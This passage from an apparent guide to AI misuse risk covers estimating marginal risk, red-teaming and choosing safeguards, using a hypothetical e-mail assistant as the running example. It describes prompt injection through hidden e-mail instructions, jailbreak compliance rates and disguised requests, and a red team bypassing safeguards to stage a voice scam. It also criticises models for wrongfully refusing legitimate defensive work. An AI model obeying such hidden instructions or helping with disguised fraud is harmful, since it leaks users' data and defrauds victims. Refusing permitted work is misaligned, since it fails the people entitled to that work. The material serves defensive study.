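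For the subscriber's fraud, the team has to estimate what fraudsters could do without the assistant, which steps it makes easier, and how many people could commit the fraud only with its help. The team can organise these estimates using the model in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), which multiplies four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each one makes, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from each success. The table applies this model to the fraud, with invented figures.

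| | No AI | Other chatbots only | With the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudsters | 50 | 80 | 80 |
| Messages each per month | 200 | 400 | 500 |
| Messages that succeed | 1 in 1,000 | 2 in 1,000 | 2 in 1,000 |
| Loss per victim | $2,000 | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| Total loss per month | $20,000 | $128,000 | $160,000 |

The assistant adds $140,000 a month to losses compared with a world without AI. No single factor rises by more than 2.5 times, but together they multiply the loss by eight. The 30 newcomers, who could not write the victims' language well enough before, account for $60,000 of the increase. A team that asked only whether the assistant writes better messages than a fraudster would have missed most of the increase.

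The estimate also depends on the steps the assistant does not help with. If bank checks limited each fraudster to collecting money from one victim every few months, most of the extra messages would achieve nothing.

The other cases have different baselines. An ordinary mail program cannot follow hidden instructions, so the whole $30,000 daily loss from them counts as marginal loss. Wrong summaries replace some mistakes that people would have made themselves. If users reading their mail without summaries would have made 500 equally costly mistakes a day, the marginal loss from summaries falls to $30,000 a day, and the two cases tie.

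*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, the 2025 companion paper, takes its baselines from historical rates, incident reports and case studies, which experts then review. Teams should state the result as an amount, not only as a percentage. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) gives the example of a 5% rise in deaths, which is far worse for heart attacks than for shark attacks because shark attacks kill very few people. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) reports that most current evaluations of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, still do not systematically compare them with existing tools.

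### A cyber test and what it left out

A model can be very willing to help an attacker and still add little risk. In *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025) wrote 100 requests for small technical tasks an attacker might need help with. Each request had two versions, one worded neutrally, as a real attacker might word it, and one that revealed the malicious purpose. They ran the requests five times on each of three models and checked whether the answers were correct.

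| Model | Complied when purpose was stated | Complied with neutral wording | Correct answers to neutral wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64% | 93% | 55% |
| GPT-4 | 68% | 99% | 52% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 81% | 90% | 33% |

Lukošiūtė and Swanda rated the risk as moderate, although these results alone might suggest it was high. They also considered how often attackers would use such help and how much harm would follow. Attackers are more likely to adopt a tool if it cuts their costs, lets them attack many victims at once, requires little skill or helps them evade defences. The harm is greater if capable attackers adopt it, if it makes new kinds of attack possible or if it lets more people take part. Answers to technical questions saved attackers some time, but a complete beginner still could not carry out a whole attack.

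Their discussion of phishing bears directly on the subscriber's fraud. The FBI recorded no notable rise in reported phishing in 2023, the year after ChatGPT's release, even though language models seem ideal for writing deceptive e-mails. Another group's count of attacks fell suddenly when a service offering free web addresses closed. Lukošiūtė and Swanda infer that phishers were probably not limited by the work of writing e-mails, though they accept that attackers may have been slow to adopt the models. They also cite an argument that some fraudsters write implausible messages on purpose, so that only the most gullible people reply. For those fraudsters, the assistant's ability to handle the replies would matter more than its ability to write a polished first message.

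The verdict of moderate risk is from February 2025 and is now outdated because models have become more capable. Murray and colleagues report that GPT-4o solved 12.5% of the tasks in Cybench, a set of 40 hacking challenges, in May 2024. By autumn 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved between 55% and 60%, and today's models are stronger. Lukošiūtė and Swanda said they would be more concerned if models could save labour by automating parts of an attack. Anthropic has since reported disrupting an espionage campaign in which AI orchestrated the cyber-attacks. The method is still useful, because a team can ask the same questions about adoption and harm each time models improve.

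### A test of help with fraud

The UK's AI Security Institute has tested something closer to the subscriber's case. In *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (February 2026), Mai, Gausen and colleagues worked with law enforcement on three scenarios: romance scams, impersonation of a chief executive, and identity theft. They wrote a version of each for an unskilled individual, a technically skilled individual and an organised group.

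Each test was a conversation of 12 fixed prompts, two for each stage of a fraud, from planning to avoiding detection and reaching more victims. One set of prompts stated the criminal purpose and another disguised it, for example as research. The researchers ran 1,674 of these conversations on 14 models, which produced 20,088 responses. A language model graded every response from 1 to 6 on actionability, or how ready the material was to use in a fraud. It also assessed whether the response gave more than a web search would.

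On actionability, 88.5% of responses scored 1 or 2, meaning the model refused or gave only generic information. Another 5.6% scored 4 or more, meaning a criminal could use the material immediately. That share was 22.5% for two "uncensored" models, which had been retrained to remove their safeguards. Disguising the purpose of a request raised the average score by 0.86 points, while adding simple jailbreaks to the system's instructions made no clear difference.

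These results are reassuring about casual misuse, but less so about a determined fraudster. Mai and colleagues used only low-effort prompts that did not adapt to the answers, whereas a fraudster can rephrase a request or switch to a weaker model. If every attempt had an independent 5.6% chance of producing usable material, 12 attempts would give about a 50% chance of at least one success. The attempts are not independent, because some models and wordings succeed much more often than others, but that also helps a fraudster who finds out which ones.

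The study's baseline is also weak, because experts judged what a web search would provide and nobody compared the models with people actually searching. The study measured help with text alone, whereas the mail assistant can read a victim's reply and send an answer. The team therefore cannot use the 88.5% as an estimate of how often its own product would be harmless.

### Quantitative models of misuse

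Murray and colleagues estimated the yearly damage from nine kinds of cyber-attack, from amateur phishing to state espionage. For each, they first estimated the four factors without AI. They broke the attack into steps from MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue and multiplied together the chances of success at each step. Then they asked how the estimates would change if attackers had a model that could solve benchmark tasks of a given difficulty. Finally, they ran many simulations, drawing values from the range of each estimate, to produce a range of possible losses.

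With the best models of autumn 2025, the estimated loss rose in seven of the nine cases, most of all for amateur phishing. None of the four factors explained the increase in every case. AI seemed to reduce the loss in the other two cases, espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies. These reductions may not be real, since Murray and colleagues attribute them partly to how the estimates treated uncertainty.

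Most of the estimates came from a language model simulating five experts, and one human expert checked the results for implausible values. Nine human experts estimated one case, ransomware attacks on small businesses, and their estimates of the increase were much larger than the language model's, in places more than ten times as large. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

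The table is well structured even though its numbers are unreliable. A colleague who thinks the mail company has overestimated the fraud can say whether the table has too many fraudsters or too many successful messages, and the team can look for evidence on that point. With a rating of "medium", they would have no specific estimate to dispute.

### How a small marginal risk can hide a large total

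The same assistant adds $140,000 a month to fraud compared with no AI, but only $32,000 compared with other chatbots. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* finds that AI developers are inconsistent about which baseline they use. It warns that if they compare new models with the riskiest ones already available, each model may look safe while the total risk becomes unacceptable.

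Suppose ten companies release assistants one after another, and each release raises fraud losses by 10%. Every company can truthfully report a small increase, but losses end up 2.6 times what they were before the first release. A post on the forum LessWrong, *marginal risk is bs*, adds that a developer can make any increase look acceptable by splitting it across smaller releases. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls this a slippery slope, although it recommends comparing models with standard tools such as internet searches.

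Competition makes the problem worse. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler et al., 2025) found that, as of October 2025, at least six AI companies referred in their safety policies to risk relative to competitors' models. Under such a policy, a company might weaken its safeguards because a rival had released a similar model with weaker ones. OpenAI allowed this only if total risk did not meaningfully increase, and promised to stay more protective than the rival. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) marked Google DeepMind down for allowing such comparisons to justify releasing a model.

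The companies argue that safeguards achieve little if misusers can go elsewhere. Williams and colleagues reply that misusers may not know about the riskier model, may find it hard to switch, or may do more harm by using two models together. The companies' argument is weaker still for accidents, which increase with the number of people exposed. A tenant who gets a wrong date from the mail company's assistant is no better off if a rival's assistant also gets dates wrong.

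Marginal risk is still useful for deciding where to put effort. If fraudsters can get equally good drafts from any chatbot, refusing to write them will prevent little fraud, and the company may do better focusing on what its own service adds, such as sending the messages and answering replies. But whether the harm is acceptable also depends on the total risk. The team should record the marginal and total figures, each with its date and baseline, and keep the no-AI baseline fixed when it repeats the analysis, so that a gradual rise remains visible.

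## Testing misuse cases by red-teaming

The mail company's ranked list records how it thinks people could misuse the assistant. Red-teamers test those ideas by trying to carry out the steps of each misuse case. A careful test of one case can take weeks, so the company should begin with the cases in its top group.

### Turning a misuse case into a test

A written misuse case contains much of the test. Its basic path becomes the tester's task, its misuser profile describes the role the tester plays, and its worst-case threat suggests what would count as a failure. The team still has to decide what access, resources and time the tester gets. The table below gives these details for three of the mail assistant's cases.

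| | Hidden instructions | Fraud by a subscriber | Wrong date in a summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Get a marked private message out of a test mailbox | Deceive a victim, played by a colleague, into agreeing to pay | Find out from the summary alone when a reply is due |
| Actor | A stranger | A lone fraudster with no technical skill | A tenant in a hurry |
| Access | Can send mail to the user, and nothing more | A new paid account with the usual limits | The tenant's own mailbox |
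| Resources | Published research and a separate account to practise on | Public chatbots and $200 | 500 realistic letters with deadlines |
| Time | Two weeks | One week | One minute per letter |
| Failure | The marker appears in anything that leaves the mailbox | The assistant writes usable messages all the way to the agreement | The summary gives a wrong date or omits the deadline |

The team should write down what counts as failure before testing starts. Suppose the assistant drafts six of the eight messages a fraud needs and refuses the other two. If nobody has defined failure, the company can call this a pass or a fail, whichever is more convenient. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) provides a bank of questions for the team to answer. Those for before the test cover which version of the product the team will test, why it chose this weakness over others,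 and how much risk is acceptable. Those for afterwards cover who is responsible for the repair and how anyone will know that it worked.

A test result also goes out of date. In *How to catch AI privacy violations in data pipelines and agent workflows*, Kota (2026) recommends recording the versions of the model, the prompt and the search system, and listing the changes that require a new test. For the mail assistant, these changes would include a new model and any change to how the software selects messages for the prompt.

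Kota calls the marker in the first column a canary, meaning harmless invented text that only the test user may read. The team puts it in a private message, sends test mail from outside, and then searches everything that leaves the mailbox, including links and calls to other software. Nobody has to judge the result, because the marker either got out or did not. Checking only whether the assistant refused would be less reliable, since private text could still leave inside a link.

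The fraud test has no such marker, so somebody has to decide whether a message is usable. Two fraud investigators could grade the messages separately and compare their grades. If they often disagree, the team needs a clearer definition of "usable" before it can trust the result.

### Matching the red team to the misuser

A red team's failure to get past the safeguards is reassuring only if real misusers would have done no better. NIST therefore asks companies to compare the red team's expertise, resources and time with those of the misuser it plays. The misuser will often have the advantage. Five testers have two weeks, whereas any number of strangers can try to attack the mail assistant for as long as it exists. To compensate, NIST suggests making the testers' task easier, for example by giving them extra access or dividing a complex task into parts. The mail company could show its testers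 the instructions it gives the model, which a stranger would have to guess.

Testers cannot defraud strangers or track somebody's partner, so some tests have to use a substitute. NIST advises that the substitute should be at least as easy to carry out as the real harm, since otherwise failing at it proves little. This is a problem for the fraud test, because a colleague who knows about the test will probably be more suspicious than a real victim. The team might therefore tell the colleague to believe any message that contains no obvious mistake.

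Testers should also have the access that the real misuser would have. A tester who plays the user's abusive partner should get the password, an unlocked phone, the answers to the security questions, and a test mailbox with a year of realistic messages. The specialist who works with survivors can then judge whether the results would help an abuser. A security engineer trying to break in from outside would be testing a different case.

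NIST wants red teams to be independent of the developer, with varied perspectives and no incentives that conflict with finding problems. It also suggests waiving the terms of service for testers, because successful tests would otherwise violate them.

Finally, NIST suggests testing at several levels: the model without safeguards, the model with them, and the complete product. If the model readily writes fraudulent messages without safeguards but the complete product does not, the company knows that it depends on the safeguards and that a fault in them would let the product write such messages too.

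### What Microsoft learned from 100 products

Microsoft's AI red team, formed in 2018, had tested more than 100 products in over 80 operations by October 2024. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes each problem by its system, actor, techniques, weakness and impact. The table below applies this scheme to one illustrative example from the paper and two real operations.

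| | Mail assistant (illustration) | Chatbot | Video service |
|---|---|---|---|
| System | An assistant that summarises e-mail | A chatbot built on a language model | An AI application that processes videos |
| Actor | A scammer | A user in distress | An attacker |
| Techniques | Hidden instructions in an e-mail | Long conversations about the user's troubles | Scanning the service and uploading a harmful file |
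| Weakness | The model confuses instructions with data | Inadequate safety training | An outdated software component |
| Impact | The user clicks a malicious link | Harm to the user's mental health | Access to internal systems |

A misuse case also contains most of this. The main addition is the weakness, which is useful because it shows who has to fix the problem. At Microsoft, the red team finds problems and leaves the fixes to the product teams.

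Bullwinkel and colleagues advise starting from the impact, as a team can when it lists misuse cases. Testers who start from a favourite technique may show that it works without finding anything that matters. A mistake could do far more damage when a model summarises patient records than when the same model helps people write stories. The choice of tests also depends on what the model can do. There is no point in testing whether a small model follows instructions written in a code it cannot read.

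Bullwinkel and colleagues also advise testing the whole system. In the video case, testers found that an outdated component would let an attacker use an uploaded file to reach the company's internal systems. The service updated the component and cut it off from the network. Asking the model questions could not have revealed this problem. They add that simple methods often worked as well as, or better than, mathematical attacks that need full access to a model, and that real attackers are more likely to use the simple methods.

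In the chatbot case, which involved no attacker, testers played people who had lost someone close, wanted advice about their mental health or intended to harm themselves, and watched how the chatbot replied. Bullwinkel and colleagues think harmful content is probably worse when an innocent user triggers it than when an attacker does, yet most research assumes an attacker. Their own scheme partly reflects this assumption, since the distressed user's conversations are classed under "defense evasion", an attacker's tactic.

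Microsoft was working with experts in psychology, sociology and medicine on guidelines for judging the replies, with examples of acceptable and risky behaviour. The mail company would need similar guidelines to test what the assistant tells a victim of abuse who asks for advice. Without them, an engineer might approve an answer that sounds kind but omits a safety warning.

Microsoft automates much of its testing with PyRIT, a free tool that can produce variations of a prompt, run them and score the answers. This lets testers test more cases and repeat a prompt enough times to estimate how often it causes a failure. In a test of gender bias, for example, Microsoft's testers sent each prompt to an image generator 50 times and labelled the pictures by hand.

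Bullwinkel and colleagues found that a language model could make simple judgments, such as whether an answer contained hate speech, but was less reliable at grading answers about medicine and cybersecurity. Models have improved since 2025, so they may now grade more of these specialized answers correctly. A company can check by having specialists grade a sample of the same answers and comparing their grades with the model's.

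In one operation, which resembles the subscriber's fraud, testers bypassed a model's safeguards and connected it to speech software so that it could hold a spoken conversation designed to deceive someone. This showed that an automated scam was possible, but did not measure how many people would believe it. The paper also includes only cases that Microsoft chose to publish, and gives no figures for problems that the red team missed and users later found.

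### A cyber test that also looks for wrongful refusals

*How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026), published in November 2026 by Scale AI, which sells red-teaming to AI developers, businesses and public bodies, reports a test of six models with 1,849 human-written prompts. The prompts covered eight kinds of help that an attacker might want and 20 tactics for getting a model to cooperate. A language model graded each answer and counted it as a violation if it was meant for attack and specific enough to act on.

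The leading open-weight model produced a violation on 44% of the prompts, or about 810. Every closed frontier model (an advanced model available only through its developer's service) stayed under 16%. The two best stayed under 1%, or at most 18 prompts.

These are shares of a chosen set of prompts, so they do not measure how often real attackers would succeed. Each prompt was a single message. Oathout and colleagues recommend testing models as coding agents that write and run programs, and scoring conversations as a whole, because attackers split a job into pieces that look harmless. A model that produced violations for under 1% of single messages might do worse over a long exchange. Scale also has a commercial interest in persuading readers that models need this kind of testing.

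Its scoring method is still useful. Graders score what the user asked for before they read the answer, because the same request looks more malicious when the answer is dangerous than when it is harmless. They then score how much closer the answer brought the user to causing harm, based on what the user would still need. For example, a user who gets an explanation of an attack still has to write the program and find a target, while one who gets a working program only has to find a target.

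The two scores together determine how serious the finding is. When a model supplies a working scanner, Scale rates the finding as medium if the user asked to check their own code and critical if the user named a target.

This method would treat a payment reminder written by the mail assistant as a more serious failure if the subscriber had admitted that the invoice was fake. That is a sensible way to judge the model, since it wrote the reminder despite a plain warning. But the victim loses the same amount either way, and a careful fraudster wouldn't admit that the invoice was fake. The company should therefore use these scores to decide what to fix in the model, and continue to rank the misuse case by the harm to victims.

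Scale also counts refusing a legitimate request as a failure. Most people who ask for security help are developers, students and defenders, who need much of the same knowledge as attackers. Oathout and colleagues write four versions of each topic and check that the model becomes more cautious as the risk rises. A model that refused all four versions would do badly on this check but get a perfect score on a test that counted only harmful answers.

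Wrongful refusals occur in practice. In *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026), Campbell, Kale and colleagues, also mainly at Scale, found that models refuse authorised defensive work when its wording resembles an attack. Their 2,390 examples came from a competition in which college students defend computer networks. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that rules based on broad topics restrict defenders too much and still fail when an attacker disguises or splits a request. It proposes weighing what an answer would contribute to an attack against its value for defence.

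The mail company has the same difficulty with requests for money. A small business that reminds 300 customers to pay looks much like the fraudulent subscriber. Suppose 1% of the assistant's 20 million daily requests, or 200,000, are for messages asking somebody to pay, and nearly all are honest. If the assistant wrongly refused 2% of the honest ones, that would be about 4,000 a day. The team should therefore run the same test on honest versions of each request, and set a limit for wrongful refusals as well as for fraudulent messages.

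### How many trials a test needs

Suppose the red team sends the assistant 300 messages with hidden instructions, and the assistant ignores the instructions every time. If the true failure rate were 1%, the chance of 300 clean trials would be 0.99^300, or about 5%. The team can therefore rule out failure rates above about 1% with 95% confidence, but not lower ones. When a test finds no failures, this upper limit on the failure rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials.

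Whether 1% is low enough depends on how often people try. If strangers send 2,000 messages a day with hidden instructions, a 1% failure rate allows 20 successes. The company based its ranking on an estimate of one success a day, or 1 in 2,000 attempts. To support that estimate, the team needs about 3 × 2,000 = 6,000 trials in which no attack succeeds.

| Clean trials | Upper limit on the failure rate | Successes this allows |
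|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 20 a day |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 6 a day |
| 6,000 | 0.05% | 1 a day |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 1 every 50 days |

The last row is for a limit of one in a billion requests, which the company might borrow from aviation. That limit would require 300,000 clean trials, which is feasible only with automation.

An assistant that only just meets a limit will usually fail the test for it. If hidden instructions succeed once in 2,000 attempts, the chance of 6,000 clean trials is only about 5%. If they succeed once in 20,000, or once every ten days, the chance rises to about 74%. A single failure doesn't prove that the assistant exceeds the limit, but the team would then need about 9,500 trials in total, with no second failure, to make the same claim. If engineers change the assistant to fix the failure, the team has to start counting again, because the earlier trials tested a different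 product.

Grading mistakes have a similar effect. The marker makes hidden instructions easy to grade, but the fraud test depends on a grader's judgement. If the grader misses one failure in five, the team needs 7,500 trials instead of 6,000 to support the same limit.

Even a very low failure rate gives little protection against a persistent attacker. At a rate of 1 in 2,000, a person who tries 1,000 times has about a 39% chance of at least one success, and a simple program can send 1,000 messages. The risk could therefore be high for a user whom somebody is targeting, even if successes average one a day.

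These calculations assume that the trials resemble real attempts and are independent of each other, and neither assumption is quite true. If the team writes 20 messages and sends each one 300 times, it has run 6,000 trials but tested only 20 ideas. If 1% of real attempts used a method outside those 20 that always works, there would be 20 successes a day that the test had not predicted.

Attackers also rework messages that nearly succeeded and share what works, so the success rate the team measured before release may be too low a month later.

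The team should run two kinds of test and report them separately. Automated trials can put an upper bound on the failure rate for known methods. To look for new methods, skilled testers need time to experiment and build on partial successes. They then describe what they tried, how long it took and what they achieved. "Three experienced testers found no way through in two weeks" is useful evidence, but nobody can convert it into a number of successful attacks a day.

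### AI red-teaming as a branch of cyber red-teaming

Security teams were simulating attacks on computer systems for decades before language models became popular. Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025), in *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, argue that AI red-teaming is a specialised form of this work and that AI and cybersecurity red teams should work together. An AI product consists of a model inside layers of ordinary software, and an attacker will use whichever part is weakest.

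The evidence comes from a review of 69 papers on cyber red-teaming and 99 on AI red-teaming. None of the cyber papers described an attack on an AI component, and none of the AI papers reported scanning a system for weak points or exploiting its ordinary software. Either kind of red team could miss an attack that combined AI components and ordinary software, and testers who looked only at the model would miss Microsoft's outdated component.

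Cyber red teams also agree on rules of engagement with the company before they start. These set out the scope, the attacker the team will imitate, the actions it must avoid, and its legal protection. The company must let the team publish its findings after a grace period, and the team must stay within the agreed limits and report problems responsibly. According to Sinha and colleagues, AI red-teaming often lacks such arrangements. They cite researchers who found a way to extract training data from a model and told OpenAI, which fixed the problem. Google later released models with the same weakness.

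Opponents of a merger believe that AI is fundamentally different from other software. They want separate centres for reporting AI flaws, and fear that cybersecurity methods would impose the wrong structure on a fast-changing field. Sinha and colleagues reply that attackers don't care whether a flaw is in the AI or in the software around it. They accept that many AI flaws have no fix, but note that security engineers already live with some unfixable flaws, such as Spectre, a family of weaknesses in computer processors.

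Their argument is convincing for hidden instructions, where a stranger attacks the product and may combine several weaknesses. It is less convincing for the subscriber, the partner and the tenant, who use the assistant as designed. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that cyber red teams deal mainly with harm to organisations, and recommend consulting psychologists, sociologists and other specialists about wider harms. If the mail company hired an ordinary cyber red team without consulting such specialists, the team would probably test the hidden instructions well but leave the other three cases untested.

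In *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) propose widening the practice much further, to seven stages of review that run from the first idea for a product to its retirement and begin with whether the problem needs AI at all. Red-teaming began in the military as a way to question plans, and they think it loses much of its value when testers see only a finished model. The mail company should ask such questions, but a team that has listed its misuse cases properly will already have asked many of them, and it still needs a narrower term for testing those cases.

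### Security theatre and missing threat models

The best-known criticism of AI red-teaming is that it can be "security theater", a display that reassures people without making them safer. Feffer and colleagues examined six publicly reported exercises, including tests of GPT-4 and Bing Chat, and found little agreement about what red-teaming involves. Several had goals as broad as finding "harmful" behaviour. In one, testers short of time kept returning to the same kind of harm because it was easy to produce, and left other kinds unexplored. Only half of the exercises led to published examples of the testers' findings.

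Feffer and colleagues relied on public reports, and they accept that companies may do better work in private. They criticize vague exercises and the presentation of red-teaming as the answer to every concern. Their criticism applies less to a test that names the misuser and defines failure, which is the kind of test their question bank is meant to produce.

Sinha and colleagues make the related complaint that jailbreak researchers often count how often a model gives a forbidden answer without asking who would want that answer or whether a web search would supply it.

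Published test material also tends to cover short exchanges. In *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 people who create or reuse collections of red-team prompts. Nineteen worked only with single messages and answers. Most were PhD students and only three came from industry, so the study is better evidence about research than about testing inside companies. But a company that relies on one of these collections will have the same gaps in its testing. If the mail company relied on single-message prompts, it would not test the subscriber's later replies to victims.

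### Neglected users and pressure to pass

Testers often know little about the people they are meant to protect. Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, interviewed 17 people in China who did red-teaming or related work. Few of them drew on research with users. Asked whom the tests were meant to protect, interviewees gave vague and varied answers, from teenagers to people who easily believe others. Some organisations tested mainly against lists of banned words. One list had four to five thousand terms, and testers checked whether they could get the system to produce them. Such a test would not catch any of the messages in the subscriber's fraud.

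Public exercises are one response to this problem. Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues (2025), in *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You*, describe three that they helped run. In a 2024 pilot with NIST, 457 people enrolled to test three systems, for example by trying to get a meal planner to give harmful advice about food. In another, with Singapore's media regulator, participants looked for bias in nine countries and languages. Kennedy and colleagues argue that such events bring in knowledge of local customs and values that a company's staff lack, and could help small firms that cannot afford a red team.

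The paper explains how the exercises worked but doesn't report how many problems they found, so the exercises are hard to compare with expert testing. Volunteers also may not be the people most at risk. A public event would probably work well for finding misleading summaries in many languages, but it would be a poor test of the partner's case, because few survivors would want to discuss their experience in a competition and an abuser might pick up ideas. A few paid sessions with a specialist would be safer for that case and probably more informative.

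Red teams can also come under pressure to find less. Eleven of the people Ren and colleagues interviewed described testing that began only after developers had built the software, and four described testing just before release. A serious finding at that stage means expensive changes and a delay. One tester recalled the boss hinting by the fifth day that the team should let the defenders win. Another team showed that it could interrupt a weather-prediction system, and angry managers ordered the team to stop. On one government project, six junior testers faced 17 senior engineers.

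We cannot tell from this sample how common the pressure is, because it is small and comes from one country, and more than half of the participants had less than a year's experience. But any company, in China or elsewhere, has a motive to prefer good news when it tests a finished product just before launch. The mail company can reduce the pressure by testing early versions of risky functions, such as automatic sending, and by having the red team report to someone who is not responsible for the launch. It also helps to write down what counts as failure before testing, because a manager who wants a different result then has to change a written rule.

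Testers may also need protection from the material they review. Several people Ren and colleagues interviewed found it distressing to review violent or pornographic output, and most of their employers offered no formal support. Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend letting testers step away when they need to and offering them mental health support.

### Products that passed and then failed

Surveys suggest that AI features can pass a company's own tests and still behave badly after release. VentureBeat (2026), a technology news site, surveyed 157 companies and found that half had released an AI agent or feature that passed internal tests and then failed a customer. Only one in 20 fully trusted automated testing. Kota reports that in VentureBeat's later surveys, 42% to 52% of companies that test before release had shipped a feature within the past year that passed and later failed.

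These figures are less alarming than they appear because they count companies, not features. If each company released ten features, and each feature had a 7% chance of failing after passing its tests, about half of the companies would report at least one failure. The companies also chose to take part, and *Enterprise AI is entering an evaluation gap* advises treating the results as a rough indication. The tests covered reliability in general, so many of the failures may have been unrelated to misuse.

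The surveys differ on whether companies are becoming more cautious. About two-thirds of companies in the first survey allowed AI agents to make some changes to live systems based on automated tests alone, or were working towards it. Plumb (2026), in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*, reports that the share was 75% in July and 56% in August. Companies seldom change their policies that quickly, so some of the drop probably reflects differences in who answered.

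The most common complaint in the first survey was that test results did not match real use. For the mail assistant, a likely cause is test material that is too tidy. An engineer who invents 500 letters tends to put one clear date in each, whereas a real landlord may mention three dates, correct one in a postscript and attach the lease as a scanned page. With the senders' and recipients' permission, the team could build its test letters from real ones and change the names.

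## Choosing safeguards and deciding on release

After red-teaming, the mail company knows which misuse cases work in practice. It must then choose safeguards, decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and release the assistant, change it or hold it back. NIST advises companies to get evidence that a safeguard works before relying on it, because many are brittle. For example, a model trained to refuse harmful requests will often comply when someone rewords them. Safeguards can also cost money and reduce users' privacy, so the team should record each one's drawbacks and how a misuser would get round it.

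| Misuse | Safeguards | Cost to legitimate users | What gets past them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden instructions | Fewer tools, marked outside text, approval before sending | Extra steps | Users who approve without reading |
| Fraud by a subscriber | Refusals, filters, sending limits, identity checks | Wrongful refusals, delays, less privacy | Requests that look honest; drafts sent from another service |
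| Tracking by a partner | Notices to the account holder, no stored history | Less convenience; a notice may cause danger | A partner who controls the phone |
| Wrong summaries | Visible sources, automatic date checks | Slower reading | Users who don't look at the source |

### Hidden instructions

The most reliable safeguard against hidden instructions is to give the model fewer tools. The assistant needs to read mail to summarise it, but it doesn't need to send any. The software could therefore make the sending tool available only when the user has asked to send something. The assistant would then be unable to send mail if a message it was summarising contained a hidden instruction to do so. The drawback is that the user would need two requests to have the assistant read an invitation and accept it. Microsoft also recommends allow lists for calls to outside services, and checks on what leaves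 the system, which would help stop private text from leaking out hidden in a link.

Marking outside text as untrusted costs users almost nothing, so the company should do it, but the model may still follow a marked instruction.

Human approval takes more time than it seems. If the assistant sends 1 million messages a day and users take five seconds to approve each one, they spend about 1,400 hours a day on approvals, to stop perhaps one attack. People who approve hundreds of harmless messages stop reading them or switch to automatic sending. The company could instead ask for approval only when a message goes to a new recipient or contains text from another conversation. If 5% of messages met either condition, approvals would take about 70 hours a day, and users would have more reason to read what they approve.

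### Fraud by a subscriber

Refusals work only when a request looks fraudulent, and a reminder about a fictitious invoice doesn't. A filter for suspicious patterns can catch more fraud, but it also stops honest customers. The ranking is based on the assumption that 80 fraudsters each send 500 messages a month, or about 1,300 a day between them. The assistant handles about 200,000 payment requests a day. If a filter caught 90% of the fraudulent messages and wrongly flagged 1% of the honest ones, it would flag about 1,200 fraudulent messages and 2,000 honest ones a day, so blocking everything it flagged would stop more honest messages than fraudulent ones. NIST suggests an automatic scan followed by human review, and the company could limit the review to accounts with many flags.

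A limit on new recipients has to be low to reduce fraud. A fraudster who sends 500 messages a month sends about 17 a day, so a daily limit of 30 would have no effect. A limit of five a day would cut the monthly total to 150 and the estimated loss from $160,000 to $48,000. But a new business with 300 customers would need 60 days to write to them all. If half the fraudsters copied their drafts into another mail service, the loss would fall only to $104,000.

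The company could lift the limit for customers who prove their identity. That would help the honest business, but the company would have to store and protect identity documents. Some people can't provide them or shouldn't have to, such as someone who has left an abusive partner and uses a different name. They should be able to keep a limited account without an identity check.

### Tracking by a partner

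The partner is the hardest misuser to stop, because they can pass almost any check the user can. The company could notify the account holder when someone uses the assistant on a new device or asks for a list of journeys. But a partner who reads the mail may see the notice first and delete it, and a notice that reaches the user could start a dangerous confrontation. The specialist who works with survivors should help decide what the notices say and where they appear. A plain line on the opening screen giving the time and device of the last use is less likely to cause trouble than an alert.

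Keeping no history of requests would protect more people, since it does not depend on catching anyone. An option to delete the history is weaker, because a partner may ask why it is empty. If the company keeps no history for anyone, an empty screen does not suggest that the user deleted something. Honest users could no longer look up old requests, but that seems a small loss.

### Wrong summaries

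To help users spot wrong summaries, the assistant can show the sentence that each date or amount came from. An automatic check of dates against the original message would have caught the error in the tenant's summary, because the landlord never wrote "30 May". It would miss a summary that picked the wrong date from a letter that contained three dates.

Visible sources help only people who look at them. For letters about housing, courts or medical treatment, the company could have the assistant quote the sender's sentence about a deadline instead of paraphrasing it. This would stop the assistant from rewriting the date, but the summaries would be longer and the assistant could still overlook the sentence.

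### Changing or dropping a function

Sometimes no safeguard is good enough. Microsoft advises that if a team cannot defend a feature without unacceptable harm, this is "a signal to rethink the feature". In the mail assistant, automatic sending is the obvious feature to rethink. Suppose 100,000 users have switched it on, and nearly all of the $30,000 daily loss from hidden instructions comes through their accounts. That is about 30 cents per user per day, or $9 a month. If automatic sending saves each user less than $9 worth of time a month, it does more harm than good. Even if it saves more, part of the loss falls on people who wrote to the user in confidence and gain nothing from the feature.

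A narrower version of the feature might keep most of the benefit. The assistant could reply automatically only to the person who wrote, and the software could show the model only that conversation, not the rest of the mailbox or the user's notes. Instructions hidden in a stranger's email could then reveal little that the stranger hadn't already seen.

### Arguing that the remaining risk is acceptable

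Some risk will remain whatever the company does. Microsoft calls this residual risk an expected property of AI systems rather than an engineering failure, but developers must still show that it is small enough. NIST asks them to assess it in light of the safeguards and the planned release, and to write down why they consider it acceptable. It also suggests leaving a margin of safety, because people who misuse the system keep learning after release. The margin should be larger when the harm is more severe or the estimate less certain.

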